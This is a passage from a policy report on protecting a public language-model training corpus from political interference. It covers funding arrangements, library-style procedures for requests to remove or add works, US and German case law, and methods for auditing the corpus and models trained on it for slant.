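Hanretty found little sign that governments used the licence fee to punish or reward broadcasters. He concluded that control over funding mattered little in the countries he studied in depth, although governments may have found appointments a more effective tool. This is weak reassurance for a selecting body, because all but one of those broadcasters were funded mainly by licence fees, and a corpus is unlikely to have one. Licence fees varied the least from year to year of the income sources Hanretty compared. Public grants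 sometimes changed by as much as 40 percent and were less stable than even advertising income.

German broadcasters have an additional safeguard, an expert commission called the KEF. The broadcasters submit their spending plans, and the commission checks whether the plans are economical and fit the broadcasters' legal duties. It then recommends a fee, which the 16 states set in a treaty that every state parliament must approve. The states may depart from the recommendation only for limited reasons, such as the burden on households, and not because they dislike the programmes.

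In 2020 one state, Saxony-Anhalt, failed to approve a fee increase. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Successful constitutional complaints regarding the First Amended State Media Treaty* (2021), this violated the broadcasters' freedom, and the court applied the new fee provisionally from 20 July 2021. The procedure has worked less well since then. The commission recommended €18.94 a month from January 2025, but the states left the fee at €18.36.

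A selecting body is too small to need a fee of its own, but it could use the same procedure. Independent experts would estimate what the corpus will cost over four or five years, and a government that wanted to pay less would have to publish its reasons. Unless a court was willing to enforce the estimate, a government that paid less would face only embarrassment. Even so, the procedure would help people tell a general savings programme from a cut aimed at one unwelcome purchase.

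An annual budget lets politicians intervene every year, and they can do harm unintentionally. Suppose a selecting body with a budget of 100 million spends 45 million on licences for newspapers and books, 40 million on staff and 15 million on computing. Its budget is then cut by 25 percent, as happened to Taiwan's public television. The body can't dismiss staff or leave its computing contract within the year, so the whole cut comes out of licence spending, which falls by 56 percent, from 45 to 20 million. Free government documents stay in the corpus, and their share rises even though the selection rule hasn't changed. A reserve equal to one year's licence payments would give the body time to spread such a cut more evenly.

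In 1967 the United States tried to protect public broadcasting by putting a private nonprofit, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, between the stations and the government. Congress also approved its funding two years ahead, so that a quarrel over one programme couldn't affect the current budget.

The arrangement doesn't seem to have removed all political pressure. Hanretty noticed that three of the corporation's presidents had resigned in the July before a closely fought presidential election, though he couldn't tell whether they were anticipating trouble. The two-year funding didn't save the corporation in 2025, because Congress took back money it had already approved.

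Approving a body's funding in advance protects it from late budgets and brief political disputes, but not from a legislative majority that wants the money back. Money is harder to take back once it is in the body's own account. A government that wants the body to be independent could therefore pay several years' costs into a foundation at the start, as long as the next government can't appoint the foundation's board.

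Companies are another source of support. Google began scanning Harvard's library books in 2006, and those scans became Institutional Books. Microsoft and OpenAI later gave money to the Harvard team that released the collection. OpenAI also supports the digitisation of rare texts at Oxford's Bodleian Library through a $50 million programme that gives universities and other institutions grants, computing and access to its models.

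This money makes a library somewhat less dependent on its ministry. A company that wants more training text has little reason to care how a corpus describes a Norwegian land reform. But it may prefer books that are out of copyright and easy to scan, which makes the corpus older, and it might not pay to digitise the records of a campaign against data centres. The company doesn't have to ask the library to leave anything out, because material stays on paper unless someone pays to scan it. It can also stop paying once it has the text it wanted.

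Harvard's donors made unrestricted gifts, which is the right form, but a library that hopes for a second gift may still scan what it thinks the donor wants. A selecting body can reduce this risk by pooling money from several companies and letting librarians set the order of scanning before they know who will pay. The body should pay for its staff and newspaper licences from public funds. If a company paid the selectors' salaries, they would be setting the sampling weights while depending on a developer that trains on the corpus.

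## Handling demands to remove or add works

A government that can't replace the selectors or cut their budget can still ask them to remove a text it dislikes or add one it favours. Companies, campaigners and private citizens will ask too, often for good reasons. Public libraries have long handled complaints about books under a written procedure, which has worked well against complaints from members of the public but poorly against demands from governments.

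### How a library answers a complaint

Toronto Public Library's *Intellectual Freedom Challenges* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Staff first talk to the person making the demand and give them the library's selection policy, which often settles the matter. Anyone who wants to continue fills in a form. A committee of experienced librarians then considers the book's reviews, the author's reputation and what else the library has on the subject. A director sends the decision in writing, and the city librarian makes the final decision on appeals.

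Under the guidelines in the American Library Association's *Reconsideration Committees*, the committee has an odd number of members, who read the whole work and report both majority and minority opinions. The book stays in the collection while they deliberate, so a complaint alone does not remove it. The association's *Statement of Policy* adds that no single employee should be able to remove a book, and that people who want to keep a book should have the same right of appeal as people who want it removed.

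Toronto's public library received five formal challenges in 2025 and rejected them all. One reader wanted the library to withdraw an introduction to Hamas, and another objected to drag queen story times. On its own initiative, the library reviewed a children's book by Jamie Oliver after the publisher stopped selling it over a stereotype of First Nations people. The review committee found the portrayal careless but not bad enough to justify withdrawal.

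In another challenge, a reader who believed that an author had falsely claimed to be Cherokee wanted the book reclassified from Indigenous to New Age. In a corpus, reclassifying works can matter more than removing them, because moving an institute's papers from "government" to "others" changes the sampling weights of both groups.

### Evidence from schools and from Canada

Five complaints in a year aren't much pressure. A better test is a survey of 739 challenges at American secondary schools, conducted by Dianne McAfee Hopkins of the University of Wisconsin. She told Viadero (1992), in *Q & A*, that schools kept the book in 61 percent of cases when the complaint was in writing and in 49.1 percent when it was oral. She attributes the difference to schools being more likely to follow their own policy once they have a written complaint. In 37 percent of cases, they hadn't used the policy.

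The data are old, and part of the gap between written and spoken complaints may reflect who was complaining. Hopkins also found that books were more likely to be kept when the complaint came from outside the school, and a principal who wants a book gone can just mention it to the librarian instead of writing.

Canadian figures for 2025 show a similar pattern. Turk (2026), in *The Rising Demands for Censorship*, counts 502 challenges that libraries reported to a national database:

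| Who objected | Challenges | Removals or cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 106 | 2 |
| Staff | 14 | 5 |
| Organisations, administrators and politicians | 22 | 0 |
| Government of Alberta | 360 | 360 |

Alberta's education minister had ordered schools to remove books with explicit pictures of sexual acts, apart from reference works. The order didn't allow a review on the merits, so the 360 cases don't show committees giving in. Many libraries don't report challenges, and 14 staff complaints are too few to give a reliable rate. Still, the other 142 challenges led to only seven removals.

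American libraries did much worse that year. According to the American Library Association's *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026), they removed 5,668 books, 66 percent of those challenged. Pressure groups, officials and library or school boards initiated 92 percent of the challenges, and individual parents initiated fewer than 3 percent. Most of the titles came from lists, and the complainants often hadn't read the books. The association relies on news stories and librarians' reports, which probably favour dramatic cases, so the true removal rate may be lower.

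### The Naval Academy's 381 books

In early April 2025 the US Naval Academy removed 381 books from its library after the office of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told it to get rid of works that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion. The order was verbal and vague, according to CBS News' *Most books pulled from Naval Academy library returned to the shelves*. The removed books included histories of feminism, a study of Holocaust memorials and Maya Angelou's autobiography.

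On 9 May the Pentagon replaced the verbal order with a memo to all its military colleges and academies. The Department of Defense's *Reviewing the Departments Military Educational Institution Library Collections* (2025) lists search terms that librarians had to use to find books for expert review. After the new search, the academy set aside about 20 books, including some it hadn't removed the first time, and put back nearly all the other books it had removed. By the Pentagon's second standard, about 95 percent of the original removals had been unnecessary.

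The 19th (2025), a news site, credits the return to public outcry, including a campaign by a retired commander. Officials quoted by CBS News credit the more specific search terms. Both may be right, since the outcry gave the Pentagon a reason to look again and the memo gave librarians terms they could apply.

An ordinary challenge would have required someone to name a book and say what was wrong with it. The verbal order required neither, so there were no stated reasons to contest in an appeal. The academy could undo its mistake because it still had the books.

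The memo was an improvement, but many of its search terms were Library of Congress subject headings, such as "White privilege (Social structure)". A subject heading describes what a book is about, so the search finds books that attack the idea of white privilege as well as those that defend it. In a corpus, the same search would take minutes and could remove hundreds of thousands of documents.

### Who is speaking when a library chooses?

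Under the government speech doctrine, the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to suppress other people's speech, but not what the government itself says. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a library's selection is the government's own speech. If it is, a court won't ask whether officials removed a book because they disliked its views.

In Board of Education v. Pico (1982), students sued a New York school board that had removed books from school libraries. Four of the nine justices thought a board may not remove books because it dislikes their ideas, and three of the four based this on the students' right to receive information. Justice Byron White cast the fifth vote to let the case go to trial but took no position on the constitutional question, so no rule had a majority.

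Arkansas Educational Television Commission v. Forbes (1998) concerned a public broadcaster that had left a minor candidate for Congress out of a televised debate. The Court held that a public broadcaster engages in speech when it selects its programmes, so outsiders generally have no right to appear. It treated candidate debates as an exception, but accepted this exclusion because the broadcaster had based it on the candidate's lack of support, not his opinions.

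In United States v. American Library Association (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that required libraries to install internet filters if they accepted federal money for internet access. Four justices relied on the broad discretion that libraries have in choosing books. Two more agreed with the result for other reasons. None of the six concluded that a library's collection is government speech.

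Officials in Llano County, Texas, removed 17 books from a public library, including a history of the Ku Klux Klan, a sex education book and several children's stories about farting. Seven library users sued. The county said it had been weeding the collection as usual, but a federal judge found that officials mainly wanted to keep readers from particular views, and ordered the county to return the books.

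The full federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi reversed that order on 23 May 2025. In the Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the 17 judges split in this way:

| Judges | Can readers invoke a right to receive information? | Is the library's selection government speech? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in the majority | No | Yes |
| 3 in the majority | No | Did not join this part |
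| 7 in dissent | Yes | No |

The first point therefore won by ten votes to seven, but only seven of the 17 judges supported the second. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains that the reasoning on government speech isn't binding precedent.

Judge Kyle Duncan, who wrote the opinion, compared a library to a museum or a poetry anthology. Choosing other people's work for a collection expresses a view, and the library's message is "These books are worth reading." He also argued that judges can't apply a test based on motive. On the smaller panel that first heard the case, two judges ruled against the county but disagreed about nine of the 17 books. A rule against removing viewpoints would also seem to protect Holocaust denial. The dissenters replied, according to Education Week (2025), that White's opinion in Pico requires courts to establish the government's motive.

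The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 December 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Little v. Llano County*). That leaves the ruling in force in three states and the question open elsewhere. The appeals court for a group of Midwestern states refused in 2024 to treat school library books as government speech, but it has since applied the doctrine to school curricula. *Walls v. Sanders* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, criticises the later decision for ignoring that pupils must attend school.

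The Washington Examiner's *Florida book ban challenge lawsuits reach appellate courts* reports that two federal judges in Florida reached opposite conclusions within two months in lawsuits challenging book bans. When judges on appeal asked the state's lawyers how far their argument went, the lawyers accepted that a school library could lawfully contain only Republican authors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is ‘Government Speech,’ Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026).

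Other defendants have lost so far. A judge ordered a Colorado school district to restore 19 books, and the district dropped its appeal three days before the hearing. Publishers Weekly's *Defendants in Crookshanks v. Elizabeth School District Abandon Appeal* (2026) includes the court's irritated reply. Jowers's *Judge orders ‘immediate’ return of books removed from 5 DOD schools* (2025) reports a similar order against the Pentagon's schools for military families. The government appealed, and in June 2026 the Freedom to Read Foundation (2026) filed a brief opposing the appeal.

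### What this means for a public corpus

The Llano ruling would stop a reader from suing over a text missing from a public corpus. If other courts also adopt the view of the seven judges, a newspaper that the selecting body rejected for its politics couldn't sue under the Free Speech Clause either.

A corpus differs from a library in ways that could persuade a court to decide otherwise. In recent cases the Supreme Court has considered whether the public would think the government was speaking, and a person who asks a chatbot about a tax reform can't see that anything was selected. Duncan reassured disappointed readers that they could buy the book elsewhere, but this person doesn't know what is missing. On the other hand, a sampling weight of three looks even more like an official endorsement than a place on a shelf does. Judges could rule either way, and a statute shouldn't depend on the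 outcome.

EveryLibrary's *Rejecting Government Speech Doctrine in Public Libraries in Little v. Llano County* quotes a footnote in which the Fifth Circuit left open whether other parts of the Constitution limit removals. Claims based on those parts would probably apply more readily to a corpus that excluded authors by race or religion than to one that excluded critics of a budget.

Protection against political selection therefore has to come from a statute. Duncan is right that motives are hard to judge, but a statute can avoid the problem by making it unlawful to remove or add a text outside the procedure, whatever the reason. A judge would then only have to check whether someone made a written request and whether a panel read the text and gave reasons. A 1995 Kansas ruling, cited by the civil liberties group NYCLU (2023), is a loose precedent. The judge treated a school district's disregard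 for its own procedure as important evidence of an improper motive.

Statutes can also give outsiders power over a collection. Florida required schools to remove a book within five days if a parent or resident said it described sexual conduct, until a court blocked enforcement, according to FIRE's *Penguin Random House LLC, et al. v. Gibson, et al*. In May 2026 Alberta passed a law that lets a minister give public libraries "any order that the Minister considers appropriate", according to the Centre for Free Expression's *Intellectual Freedom*. The law governing the body that selects works for the corpus should expressly deny ministers that power.

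The seven Llano judges treat the fact that the government pays and chooses as a reason for courts to stay out, but German courts treat the state's role in setting up and financing public broadcasters as a reason to keep politicians at a distance. The rulings that limited politicians' seats at ZDF and protected the broadcasting fee both follow the German reasoning.

These rulings protect the institution and don't give an author a right to be on air. They also concern broadcasting, and a court might not extend them to training data. A German selecting body would need a statute too, but it would have a better chance of persuading a court to strike down a law that put a minister in charge.

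### Where a corpus differs from a shelf

Most demands to remove text from a corpus will probably be unrelated to politics. People will find their medical details in a court ruling, publishers will find pirated articles, and someone will win a defamation case. But a politician who wants to hide a scandal can use the same grounds, and a removal list like Norway's doesn't let outsiders tell political requests from the others.

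The remedy should be no broader than the complaint. If an article about a minister's expenses includes a home address, the selecting body can mask the address and keep the article. If a complaint alleges defamation, the body should ask for a court ruling or a correction by the publisher, because it can't hold a trial. A copyright owner has to prove ownership but doesn't have to explain the request.

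Libraries also restrict bulk complaints. The American Library Association's *Formal Reconsideration* recommends one title per form and a limit on how many titles a person can challenge at a time. A publisher with 50,000 articles in a corpus can't reasonably fill in 50,000 forms, so owners should be able to list their works together. Anyone else should have to challenge works one by one. A request to remove everything on a subject, like the Pentagon's, amounts to a proposal to change the selection rule, and the board should decide it after a public consultation.

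Removing a text temporarily matters more in a corpus than in a library, where a book that returns after six weeks has missed only six weeks of readers. If a corpus comes out once a year, a text that is missing on the release date is missing from every model trained on that edition. If a complaint were enough to suspend a text, somebody could file hundreds just before the release to keep texts out. A text should therefore stay in until there is a decision on the complaint.

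### Demands to add

A government can get the same result by adding text as by removing it. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 texts of equal length about a railway contract, 400 from the transport ministry and 600 from its critics. The ministry could raise its share from 40 to 57 percent either by getting half of the critics' texts removed or by adding 400 brochures. The 300 authors whose texts were removed might complain, but adding brochures would leave no such authors. Tice and colleagues' experiments also suggest that adding text can change a model more than removing it does.

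The American Library Association's *Gifts and Donations* includes a model policy under which libraries judge gifts by the same criteria as purchases. If a corpus followed this rule, a ministry's brochures would go through the same panel as a campaigner's pamphlet and count towards the ceiling on government text. With a ceiling of half, each of the 800 ministry texts would get a weight of 0.75, so that together they would count as much as the 600 from critics.

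People whose text the selecting body refused also need a way to appeal. Most library challenge procedures cover books already in the collection, so an author whose book the library never bought can't use them. The selecting body should give reasons for refusals on the same terms as for removals.

### A procedure with deadlines

Without deadlines, a panel can decide a request by ignoring it. The public log in *Library Media Services*, from Fort Bend ISD in Texas, lists an April 2024 challenge to *A Clockwork Orange*. The outcome of that challenge was posted in February 2025, while the outcomes of others from the same month appeared within weeks. Another district's *Library Policies* call for the committee to meet within 14 school days and for the book to stay in circulation until all appeals are over.

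A selecting body could use these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Day 0 | The requester identifies the text and gives a reason in writing. Ministers use the same form as everyone else. |
| Log | Day 3 | The body publishes the request, without private details. |
| Urgent protection | Day 5 | Staff mask details that could endanger someone, such as an address. Everything else stays in. |
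| Legal claims | Day 30 | A lawyer and a curator decide together on privacy, copyright and defamation. |
| Other objections, and additions | Day 45 | A panel of five reads the whole text and publishes its reasons, including any dissent. |
| Appeal | 15 days after the decision | The requester, author, publisher or any user of the corpus can appeal. |
| Final decision | 30 days after the appeal | People who took no part in the first decision decide. |

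The longest route takes 90 days, so if the body fixes the contents of its yearly release on 1 September, it can settle every request that arrives by 3 June. If it misses a deadline, existing texts stay in and new ones are added if the rights are clear and the publisher is below its ceiling, so an official who wants to keep a text out gains nothing by delaying.

Suppose a former transport minister writes on 3 May to demand the removal of 120 newspaper articles about the railway contract, on grounds of privacy. By 8 May staff have found her home address in two of them and masked it. On 2 June the lawyer and the curator refuse the rest of the request, because the articles are about her conduct in office. She appeals on 17 June and loses on 17 July, six weeks before the contents are final. The log for that summer might look like this:

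| Who asked | Request | Ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former minister | Remove 120 articles on a railway contract | Privacy | All kept, two addresses masked |
| Transport ministry | Add 400 brochures on the same contract | Public information | Admitted at a weight of 0.75 |
| Newspaper | Remove one article | Court ruling on defamation | Removed, correction added |
| Private person | Not published | Privacy | Name masked in one court ruling |

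A public log cannot describe the last entry in full without drawing attention to the details that the person wanted hidden. But a minister could also use confidentiality to hide an improper demand. An outside auditor should therefore read the confidential entries, and the body should publish how many there are for each publisher and subject. Readers could then see if one newspaper had lost a hundred times as many articles as its rivals, without learning any names.

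The procedure can't stop a parliament from ordering removals by law. When a law requires removals, the American Library Association advises libraries to obey, keep detailed records and store the withdrawn books so that they can reshelve them if a court overturns the law. The body should do the same and log the order with the name of whoever signed it. It would not act on a verbal order until somebody put it in writing.

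### Putting texts back

The body can easily restore removed text if it never edits its master copy. It can keep a separate list of exclusions and apply it when building each release, so restoring a document only means deleting a line from the list. Any exclusion without a logged decision would lapse at the next release. An institution that the same ministry doesn't control, such as a university library, should hold a second copy, because new management could delete the master copy. Licences for newspaper text would have to allow the second copy.

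Privacy law or a court sometimes requires the body to erase a text even from a sealed archive. The body can then keep a hash, a short code calculated from the text, which lets staff recognise the text if it turns up again but not reconstruct it. Staff also have to look for other copies, since a document such as a court ruling may be in several tranches.

Removing a text from the corpus doesn't change models that developers have already trained on it. The log should therefore list every release that contained the text, and the body should notify the developers who downloaded those releases. If the text makes a false claim about someone, a developer can then block that claim in its chatbot's answers, which is quicker than training a new model.

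If a government had 5,000 articles wrongly removed in one year and a court reinstated them the next, models trained in between would still lack them. The body could publish the restored articles as a separate supplement for continued pretraining, so that developers don't have to retrain from scratch. Because these articles would come late in training, even a small supplement might fill much of the gap, though nobody has tested this with newspaper articles.

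## Publishing the record and testing the corpus for slant

A log of removal requests covers only texts that somebody complained about. To check a whole corpus for slant, an outsider also needs a record of what the selectors accepted and rejected, and ways to test both the text and the models trained on it. Each test misses some kinds of slant, and omissions are the hardest to find.

### What a useful record contains

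The National Library of Norway's *Freely available documents from Norwegian state institutions (Målfrid 2026)* (2026) is a good example of how to publish text that anyone may copy. It contains 2.6 billion tokens from 720 state websites, which the library crawled in December 2025 and January 2026. Each document comes with its web address, crawl date, detected language and hash. The counts by language show 570 million tokens of English but only 170 million of Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two written forms.

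The hashes let anyone compare two editions. If the hash for an address has changed, so has the text, and if an address has disappeared, the page is no longer in the corpus. But an outsider can't tell whether a ministry took the page down or the library left it out, so the library would have to give a reason for each document it drops. The crawler follows robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should leave alone, so a ministry could keep an embarrassing report out of the corpus by adding one line to that file.

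The record for Harvard's books documents some of what is missing. Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes, and Cargnelutti and colleagues couldn't retrieve 70,922 of them. They say they don't fully know why, but suspect that Google never scanned some of them. Their counts also let readers check the headline figure that about 60 percent of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920. Nearly a third of the volumes have no usable date, and among those that do, the share is 89 percent.

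A version history should cover the processing as well as the list of works. *Institutional Books* (2026) documents a newer edition with the same 983,000 volumes but about a tenth less text, 217 billion tokens instead of 242 billion. The new processing removes scanning noise and duplicates, and the team published the software, so anyone can check whether it removed anything else.

A selecting body should publish similar figures for every tranche: the sources, the token counts before and after filtering, the sampling weight, and the number of works it refused for each reason.

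### When copyright forbids releasing the text

For licensed newspapers, the body can publish a table with one row per article, giving the newspaper, date, token count, sampling weight and hash. Publishers and researchers with a copy of the newspaper could then check which articles are in the corpus. The body would also have to publish its rules for cleaning the text, because changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. If it releases the table before training starts, outsiders can notice later changes to the selection.

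Publishing every five-word sequence in each article would be a mistake, although researchers need these sequences to search for copied text. Neighbouring sequences share four words, so software could use the overlaps to rebuild most of the article. An auditor could instead give the library a program to run on its own computers, and the library would publish only the totals. This would probably comply with Norway's ban on passing the newspaper corpus to third parties. To confirm that the library used the real corpus, the auditor could pick a few hundred rows of the table at random and check those articles on site.

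### The EU's summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Developers must name their large public datasets, list the main web domains they took text from, and describe other sources in general terms. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

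A completed form would reveal little about slant. Developers give the amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. For text they crawled themselves, they list the top 10 percent of domains by size, but not how much came from each. For works licensed from rightsholders, they say only that they have a licence and whether it covers text, images or something else. A developer that licensed a hundred varied newspapers and one that licensed only pro-government newspapers could give the same answers.

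Developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public datasets of that type they used. In the earlier land reform example, a corpus of 1.2 billion tokens supplied 40 percent of the text on the reform. The developer still would not have to name it if they used more than 40 billion tokens from public datasets of that type.

Developers were slow to publish summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five by January 2026, including a Microsoft document that only resembled the form, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss Apertus models had the best summary, with 93 percent for transparency. Bria scored 95 percent for usefulness, but it trained its model only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little. A high score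 therefore shows that a developer filled in the form well, but an outsider may still be unable to use the summary to detect slant.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests three weeks later. But the European Commission has ruled out checks on whether a developer used particular works, so a selecting body can't leave auditing to the AI Office.

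### Searching for copied text

With access to the text, an auditor can search it for passages that a government wrote. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the website of Waight and colleagues' project, describes how they did this. Software divides each document into words and lists every sequence of five consecutive words. It then compares the list with those of known state articles. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula is:

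similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

Scores range from zero, for two documents with no sequences in common, to one, for two with the same sequences. The researchers counted a document as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against a state article.

Suppose a ministry's press release has 400 words and therefore 396 sequences. A news article of the same length that copies 100 consecutive words shares 96 sequences with it and scores 0.24, which is a match. If the article has 1,600 words, the score falls to 0.12 and the search misses it. The search also misses a complete copy of the press release if it is inside a document more than about 25 times as long. Dividing long documents into short passages before the search would largely solve this problem.

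Rewording is harder to deal with, because changing every fifth word or translating the text leaves no sequence intact. The search can also produce misleading matches, for example when a journalist quotes a minister at length to refute him. Waight and colleagues think they captured some of the Chinese state's direct intervention in the media but almost none of its indirect effects, so their count is probably too low.

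The method also needs a collection of known government text. In Norway, the library could compare its licensed newspapers with the documents from the 720 state websites and publish a match rate for each newspaper.

### Searching for what is missing

If selectors removed every article that criticised a reform, the number of copied government passages in the corpus would stay the same. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) show how much such gaps can matter. They matched the web addresses of state and public media to State Media Monitor's grades and extracted 118 million of these outlets' articles from the FineWeb training corpora. Among the English articles, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

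The last part of the increase happened mainly because the data lost most of its pages from independent outlets. Until mid-2024, about 60 of every 100 pages came from controlled outlets and 40 from independent ones. Then publishers began blocking crawlers, and independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. If controlled pages stayed at 60 and independent pages fell from 40 to between four and five, the controlled share would reach 93 percent.

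Controlled pages fell from roughly 0.36 percent of all English pages in early 2017 to 0.18 percent in 2025. An auditor who counted only these pages would have wrongly concluded that the situation had improved.

Li and colleagues applied the 2025 grades to every year, although some outlets' independence had changed. With the 2022 grades, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 percent, so the trend doesn't depend on using the 2025 grades.

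An auditor can find omissions in a national corpus by comparing it with a list of what was available, such as the legal deposit catalogue. Suppose the catalogue lists 600 articles about the land reform from one newspaper and 300 from another, and the corpus contains 540 of the first newspaper's articles (90 percent) and 120 of the second's (40 percent). The second newspaper's scans may simply be worse, but the body that selects the texts would have to explain the difference. Norway's national library keeps the deposit collection and also selects the training text, so a university should hold a copy of the catalogue.

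Software can also sort documents by political leaning, but it may make more mistakes about one side. The classifier that Ceron and colleagues used correctly labelled 75 percent of right-leaning articles in a set of American news, but only 59 percent of left-leaning ones. Ignoring articles it wrongly labels as political, the classifier would find 750 right-leaning articles and 590 left-leaning ones in a corpus with 1,000 of each, so the corpus would appear to lean right. Anyone who publishes such counts should therefore also publish the error rates for each side.

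### What Norway's Mímir project measured

An auditor can measure how a tranche affects a model by ablation, which means training versions of the model with and without that tranche. Norway's National Library, working with two universities, did this in its 2024 Mímir project to find out how much copyrighted books and newspapers improve Norwegian language models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

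The team built a base corpus of 40 billion words from web pages, government reports, older books and other sources. An extended corpus of 82 billion words added the copyrighted books and newspapers, along with more foreign text to keep the balance of languages. The researchers trained a model from scratch on each corpus. They also trained two copies of Mistral 7B, an existing model that had been trained mostly on English, one on each corpus. All four models processed 256 billion tokens.

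The team then trained nine copies of the base model further, each on a different selection of copyrighted text. It also fine-tuned the four main models on nearly 5,000 instructions. The 17 models had seven billion parameters each, and training them took 270,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Because the institutions used different machines, each first trained the same small model as a control, and the results were nearly identical.

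The team tested the models on 28 tasks and compared the average scores with those of the base model:

| Text added to the base corpus | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| All books and newspapers (the extended corpus) | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone helped almost as much as all the material combined. Fiction lowered the average but made the model's writing more varied. Part of the gain from newspapers and nonfiction may be due to extra training, because the models given selected text trained for 16 percent more steps than the base model.

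The copyrighted text made very little difference to the models that started from Mistral. Fine-tuning also seemed to narrow the gap between the base and extended models.

Mímir tested models on tasks that included translation, summarising and general knowledge. One test measured bias about race, religion, gender and similar characteristics, but none measured whether a model favoured a party or a ministry. Adding newspapers to the corpus could therefore improve a model's Norwegian and also change its political stances, and the political change would not show up in these scores.

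After de la Rosa and colleagues told their partners the results, some rightsholders demanded a new interpretation of their agreements. The team then couldn't release the base models as planned, so it removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained new ones. Before anyone knows the results, a selecting body should get permission to publish its test models.

### Using the same design to test for slant

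To test how its government documents affect a model, a selecting body could continue training three copies of the same model: one on the existing mix, one on that mix plus the government documents, and one on that mix plus the same amount of newspaper text on the same subjects. All three would get the same number of training steps and the same fine-tuning. Judges who don't know which model wrote each answer would then decide whether it favours the government.

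If 50 percent of the first model's answers favour the government, 61 percent of the second's and 54 percent of the third's, the government documents have an effect of seven percentage points compared with newspaper text. Without the third model, the body would report an effect of eleven points and attribute to the documents changes that any text on those subjects might cause.

Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next, so the body should train each version several times. Some of Mímir's runs on selected text took 7,500 hours of computing each. Nine runs of that length, three for each version, would take 67,500 hours, or a quarter of what Mímir used. A first test could take much less computing. If the library has kept its 17 models, researchers could ask them political questions without training new ones.

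The body should run the test on the kind of model that developers will build. Mímir's results suggest that a tranche adds little to the language skills of an existing foreign model, but it could still change the model's stances. Scripted Chinese articles shifted the answers of Llama 2, which was also an existing model. The body should ask the questions both before and after fine-tuning, since a developer may start from either version.

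### Asking the same question in two languages

Anyone with access to a finished model can ask it the same political question in two languages and compare the answers. Waight and colleagues used this test to link press freedom to how commercial models describe governments. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for a later model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries.

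If a model answers differently in two languages, that doesn't prove the corpus is the cause. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that these influences are hard for outsiders to separate. If a Norwegian model praises the government more in Norwegian than in English, fine-tuning could be the reason.

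Finding no difference between the two languages can also mislead, because a model that gives the same slanted answer in both would pass the test. Waight and colleagues note that companies could remove the difference by translating questions behind the scenes or by extensive fine-tuning, without removing the institutional influence.

A selecting body that has trained models with and without a tranche can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking both models the same question in the same language. It could also ask a model about the same proposal twice, changing only the name of the party behind it, and see whether the model's assessment changes.

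Small changes in wording can affect the answer, so one version of each question isn't enough. Ceron and colleagues combined six wordings of each statement with twelve sets of instructions to make 72 versions. They collected 30 answers to each, or 2,160 per statement.

### How many questions are enough?

Waight and colleagues asked Llama 2 144 questions. For a model that favours neither side, the margin of error with that many questions is:

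margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 144) = 0.082

With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points in either direction, so a result of 55 percent could easily come from a model with no slant. If a model's true rate of favouring the government were 55 percent, the test would detect the slant only about one time in five.

To detect a shift from 50 to 55 percent four times out of five, while raising a false alarm in one test out of 20, the testers need this many questions:

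n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The number rises quickly for smaller shifts:

| True share of answers favouring the government | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

These have to be different questions. Eleven questions in 72 versions each would produce 792 answers, but the answers to different versions of a question tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.5, the 792 answers are worth about as much as 22 independent questions:

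792 / (1 + 71 × 0.5) ≈ 22

An overall average can also hide a strong slant on one subject. Suppose the test covers 39 subjects with 20 questions each. A model that favours the government in 90 percent of its answers about the land reform and in 50 percent of its other answers would average 51 percent, which looks balanced. On the land reform alone it would score 18 out of 20, and a balanced model would score that high only about once in 5,000 tests. The testers should therefore report each subject separately. With 39 subjects, the usual limit of one false alarm in 20 would produce about two false alarms, so they would need a stricter limit for single subjects.

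### Who should run the tests

The selecting body can publish the record and count its own tokens, but it shouldn't test the corpus for slant, and neither should the ministry that pays for it or a developer that uses it. University researchers are the obvious choice in Norway, since the library may let them train research models on the newspapers. But Norwegian universities depend on the state for money, so a foreign university should write the test questions and judge the models' answers, which it can do without seeing the corpus.

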